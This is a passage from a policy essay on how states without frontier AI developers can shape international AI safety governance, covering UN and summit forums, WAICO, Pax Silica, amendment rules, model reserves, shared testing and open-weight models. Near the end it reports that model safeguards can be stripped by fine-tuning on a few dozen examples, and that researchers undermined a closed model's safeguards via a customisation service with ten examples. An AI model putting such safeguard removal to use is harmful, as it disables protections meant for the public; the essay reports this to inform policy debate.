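The Call creates no agency, sets no thresholds, and doesn't mention the seats, votes or funding that would decide how much influence its signatories got. Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). If its board copied the IAEA's, Norway and Kenya would have to compete for elected seats, while the frontier states would keep their seats without election.

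The power to "convene states" is also limited. Suppose a model in California crossed a threshold for designing pathogens. The institution could call a meeting, but the Call doesn't say whether the developer would have to wait for the meeting's outcome. Someone would also have to tell the institution about the crossing, and at first only the developer might know.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the proposal the same day, in a post quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). But only member states can create such an institution, and the Call sets no date or process for negotiating one. The next day, at the General Assembly, Trump rejected any international scheme for governing AI.

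Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil-rights group in Berlin, objected that negotiating a global agreement would take years while companies carried on (cash.ch, *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). He wants the EU and the United States to enforce the AI Act and existing laws against hacking. Aguirre (2026) argues in *Statement* that every country should immediately license developers, make them liable for harm, and shut out companies that can't meet basic safety requirements.

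Speed matters because a threshold agreed after three years of talks could already be badly out of date. But national enforcement is much more useful to Germany, which can rely on the EU's law and market, than to Kenya, which has little leverage over OpenAI. A government can also enforce its own laws while it negotiates, so the slow pace of negotiations is mainly a reason not to delay enforcement until they end.

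France started a separate initiative in November, the "Paris call for AI safety and security". Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain joined, along with ten companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings, and shut systems down when something goes wrong. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also lists Japan as a supporter and describes a planned public repository of risk assessments in a standard format.

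The Paris call isn't binding, and Google and Meta hadn't signed. But the repository could help a government without its own evaluators. A regulator in Nairobi could use it to compare two companies' assessments of the same risk, which is hard when each company uses its own categories.

### Where these states can raise the issue

Non-frontier states have several forums to choose from. None of them can currently impose a safety standard on a developer.

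| Forum | Participants | Who sets the agenda | Does its output bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN members, with companies, researchers and civil society | The General Assembly and two co-chairs | No |
| Geneva AI summit, June 2027 | Those Switzerland invites | Mainly Switzerland, as host | Probably not, though companies may make pledges |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 29 founding states | China proposed and hosts it; the formal rules are unclear | The founding agreement is a treaty, but sets no known duties for developers |
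| Pax Silica | 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit | The US State Department | No |

The UN Global Dialogue is the most inclusive forum. El Salvador and Estonia chaired its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Small states can therefore influence the agenda, although the General Assembly had already chosen broad themes such as the AI divide, safety and human rights. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preparations drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Only governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

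This difference could make safety standards a lower priority in any forum that governments control. A government whose hospitals lack computers understandably cares more about getting AI than about restraining it. Testing is one subject that serves both aims, because training evaluators in Kenya would build local skills and help Kenya judge foreign models.

The Dialogue may not last long enough to produce much. Its mandate ends after its second session, due in New York in May 2027, whereas the UN's scientific panel has a three-year term. Unless the General Assembly extends the Dialogue, governments will have only one more session to turn the panel's findings into proposals.

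The Geneva summit a month later is the next in a series that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. The summits' focus has changed considerably with the host. Britain concentrated on catastrophic risks, while France in 2025 gave much more attention to investment and public benefits. Switzerland can therefore decide how prominent frontier safety is on the agenda, which is unusual power for a country without a frontier developer. But it can't make the participating countries agree. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration.

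China offers a more permanent organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Its founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. The news site Arab48 also lists Brazil, Serbia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, and counts ten African and twelve Asian members.

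WAICO's stated aims are to promote cooperation and keep AI beneficial, safe and fair. The announcements of the signing don't cover how members will vote, who will pay, or when the agreement takes effect. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought WAICO was mostly about appearances, with no Western members and few African ones. The criticism about African membership seems unfair if ten of the 29 founders are African. The lack of Western members is a more serious problem for safety, because an organisation without the United States can't set rules for most frontier developers, and nobody has shown that WAICO will set any for Chinese developers.

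Kazakhstan has joined WAICO and Pax Silica and signed the Finnish and Norwegian Call. This is a sensible policy for a middle power while membership involves few obligations, because the country can be heard in both camps without choosing between them. The policy would become harder to maintain if each camp adopted its own safety test and required members to reject models that had passed only the other's.

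### Everyone at risk or the few who can comply

The simplest argument for including every state is that all of them are exposed to the danger, so Namibia has as good a claim as Germany to a say in how much risk is acceptable. The argument is weaker for technical choices, such as how many attempts a model should get at each test question.

A more practical argument is that states left out of the negotiations have less reason to enforce the rules and might host developers escaping them. But most states couldn't host frontier training. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites 2024 research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics processors (GPUs) used for AI. China and the United States together had 49 of the regions with GPUs, and all other countries combined had 52.

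By that measure, preventing havens would require the cooperation of a few dozen countries, not all 193. The count leaves out private data centres and is already old, and a Gulf state with cheap energy could join the list within a few years. Running a stolen model in a haven would also take far fewer chips than training a new one there. Still, the fear of havens mainly justifies including states that have chips or could soon get them, while the argument from exposure justifies including every state.

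A small founding club could act faster and agree on rules its members can carry out. It could also keep secrets better. Suppose a set of dangerous virology questions is useful only while developers and terrorists haven't seen it, and each government with a copy has a 1% chance a year of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak a year is then about 5% with five governments and 86% with 193.

Secrecy justifies limiting who sees the test questions, but many states can still vote on the test's purpose. A large assembly could decide that no model may give a novice meaningful help in making a pathogen, and leave a small group of evaluators to write the questions. A better argument for a small club is that a standard needs agreement among the states able to comply with it. If a majority of UN members voted for a strict rule and the United States and China ignored it, the rule would apply to almost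 no frontier models. The objection to a duopoly is that the two frontier states could use a small club to control everyone else.

### Whether latecomers can change the rules

Many proposals deal with this conflict by starting with a few states and admitting more later. But the founders have an incentive to settle the most important questions before other states join.

States without frontier developers can lose influence if they join a standards body after its members have agreed on the rules. Norway faced this problem when it applied to join the European Economic Community. On 30 June 1970, the Community opened accession talks with Norway, Britain, Denmark and Ireland. The same day, its six existing members agreed that their fishing boats should have equal access to one another's waters, although the best fishing waters belonged to the applicants. The applicants negotiated temporary exceptions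 for coastal areas but couldn't remove the principle. Norwegian voters rejected membership in 1972, partly because of fishing.

The Antarctic Treaty is a more encouraging example. Twelve states signed it in 1959. Other states can join, but they take part in decisions only if they carry out substantial scientific research in Antarctica, for example by building a station. India met this condition in 1983 and China in 1985, and 29 of the 58 parties had decision-making status by 2024. Decisions require consensus, so any of the 29 can block a new rule.

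An AI agreement could adopt a similar condition, giving a state a vote once it had a testing institute that met a published standard, whether or not it had a frontier developer. Kenya could probably meet that condition long before it could train a frontier model, especially if other members helped to pay for the institute. The condition would also give governments a reason to build testing institutes, which the regime needs. But poorer states would wait longest for a vote, as they did under the Antarctic Treaty. Malaysia spent years attacking that treaty at the UN as a rich countries' club before joining in 2011.

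States that join later can use their votes to change existing rules only if the amendment procedure allows it. Suppose six founders write a rule that members can amend by a two-thirds majority. Twelve newcomers voting together could then amend it even if every founder objected, because they would hold twelve of the eighteen votes. If amendments require consensus, any founder can block a change, however many states join.

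States that expect to join late should care more about the amendment procedure than about an invitation to the first meeting. A founding text could also make its technical rules expire after, say, five years unless a majority of the enlarged membership renewed them. Newcomers would then have bargaining power at a known date. The founders might dislike this, but they could still act quickly at the start, which is the best reason to begin with a small group.

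### What these states can offer

Non-frontier states probably have the most economic leverage when they combine their markets. Some also have assets that frontier states want. When Norway joined Pax Silica, Helberg stressed its critical minerals and its sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, according to GovConExec. Other states can offer land and electricity for data centres. These assets may get a country into a supply-chain group, but so far they have not given any country a formal say over safety standards. A minister with minerals to sell could ask for both membership and a say over standards, and would have the most leverage before signing the contract.

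Governments can also offer restraint, such as a promise not to host unlicensed training. What they get in return has to last, because a country that has let its frontier engineers leave can't easily resume the work if the United States later threatens to end its access to American models. A state that gives up both its own development and its vote therefore takes a large risk by relying on the supplier's goodwill.

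### Access that someone else can switch off

States without frontier developers risk losing access to models if the United States restricts them. After the June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models, Washington restored access to Mythos 5 on 30 June only for a limited group of pre-approved American government bodies and participants in a cybersecurity project. Fable 5 returned to the market the next day with stronger safeguards. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* concludes that Washington had shown it could decide who gets frontier AI and cut off access instantly.

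At the G7 summit that month, leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to American models (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued that Europe could offer its growing market for industrial AI in return for American frontier models, and called sharing technology a mutual interest (The National, *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*, 2026). But the scheme would let the United States decide who is trusted, and allies who wanted to keep that status might hesitate to block an unsafe American model.

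The nuclear industry has a partial solution to dependence on a single supplier. Since 2019 the IAEA has kept 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, enough to fill the core of one large power reactor. Donors including the United States, the EU, the United Arab Emirates and Norway paid for it. A member state can buy fuel from this reserve if its normal supply fails for political reasons and it meets the agency's safeguards conditions. These rules are agreed in advance, and the original supplier can't stop the sale.

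A similar reserve for AI could keep copies of tested models in a secure data centre in a third country. Members could use them remotely if a supplier cut them off for reasons unrelated to safety, which would protect hospitals and power companies from a sudden loss of service. Unlike uranium, which keeps for decades, a model can fall far behind within a year, so developers would have to deposit new versions regularly. They would also worry about theft, and Washington would have to promise not to use export controls to block deposits. The reserve would therefore be more useful for keeping essential services running than for helping countries stay at the frontier.

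### Shared computing and testing

These states could also build frontier models together. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) proposes that "bridge powers" pool computing, specialised data and researchers to reach the frontier and then keep pace with it. The Paris Peace Forum's summary, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, estimates that European public computing projects could contribute more than €20 billion of capacity, and says that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China.

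The figure for researchers is less encouraging than it looks, because it includes people such as Indian-born scientists who work in California and don't want to leave. Computing capacity is a bigger obstacle. The EU hosts about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, while the five largest American owners average about 14% each. Even if the EU put all the chips it hosts into a single project, the project would have about a third as much computing power as a typical company in that group, and some of those chips belong to the same American companies.

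Pooling resources could still produce a good model below the frontier and preserve the skills needed to judge models built by others. Experts consulted by the EU's AI Office called such models an imperfect substitute for frontier ones, according to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings*. They recommended securing access from trusted partners and identifying Europe's leverage across the supply chain. A successful joint project would also make some of its members frontier states, which would give them less reason to support strict limits on frontier training.

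Testing is cheaper and brings influence more directly. A government with good evaluators can challenge a developer's results and send people to the committees that write the tests. In November 2026, Britain and Norway agreed to explore sharing testing methods and knowledge of advanced models' risks, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. Norway could learn from Britain's AI Security Institute without first building one as large.

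But even Britain's institute needs access to the models. TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu* reported in autumn 2026 that the Trump administration had lifted a block on giving American models to the institute, which could then test them early. Washington could reimpose the block. An agreement that promises testing capacity should therefore guarantee approved evaluators access to models and pay for their staff and computers. Otherwise, a well-equipped laboratory in Nairobi could test only models that were already public.

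Little money is available for any of this. The Call offers none, and Pax Silica's three advertised grants of between $1 million and $50 million are for a system to track and speed up shipments of chips and minerals, beginning with Panama's ports. Even a tenth of the ozone treaty's fund for developing countries would pay for many evaluators. If recipients shared control of the money, as they do in the ozone fund, donors couldn't easily use it to buy agreement.

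### Open-weight models and dependence

For many countries the most valuable benefit is open-weight models, which are already free and can be adapted to local languages. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting these models would deepen poorer countries' dependence, because most can't train an alternative. Users would have to send their data to foreign providers or turn to unofficial copies, and regulators might then see less of how people use AI.

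Cheap hosted services are only a partial answer to this argument. The cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. But a provider can still end a cheap service or change the model, while a ministry that runs its own copy can keep a version that works.

The safety case for restricting downloads of model weights is that anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. Gomes cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that this takes only a few dozen training examples and a few minutes. In a separate 2024 experiment, researchers used OpenAI's own customisation service to undermine the safeguards on one of its closed models, with ten examples and for less than $0.20. Gomes concludes that restricting downloads leaves the underlying weakness in place.

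That is true, but OpenAI can inspect the training examples, close the customer's account or withdraw the model. Nobody can do that with a copy on a private computer. If the model helps someone make a pathogen, the country that most needed free access is as exposed to the outbreak as any other.

Gomes proposes building safeguards into hardware, so that chips could prove which workloads they were running and limit unverified ones. This could work for new chips in large data centres, but it would do little about the millions of processors already in use or models small enough to run on a laptop. Gomes acknowledges the problem of older hardware, which matters more as small models improve.

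Restricting models for their tested capabilities would be easier to defend than restricting them for being open. A model that translates medical advice into Swahili could stay open as long as tests showed it had no dangerous biological knowledge. Most users would lose little under this rule at present, but they would lose more if nearly all the best general-purpose models had dangerous abilities. States asked to accept the rule could reasonably demand hosted access on guaranteed terms and a vote on which abilities are too dangerous to release.
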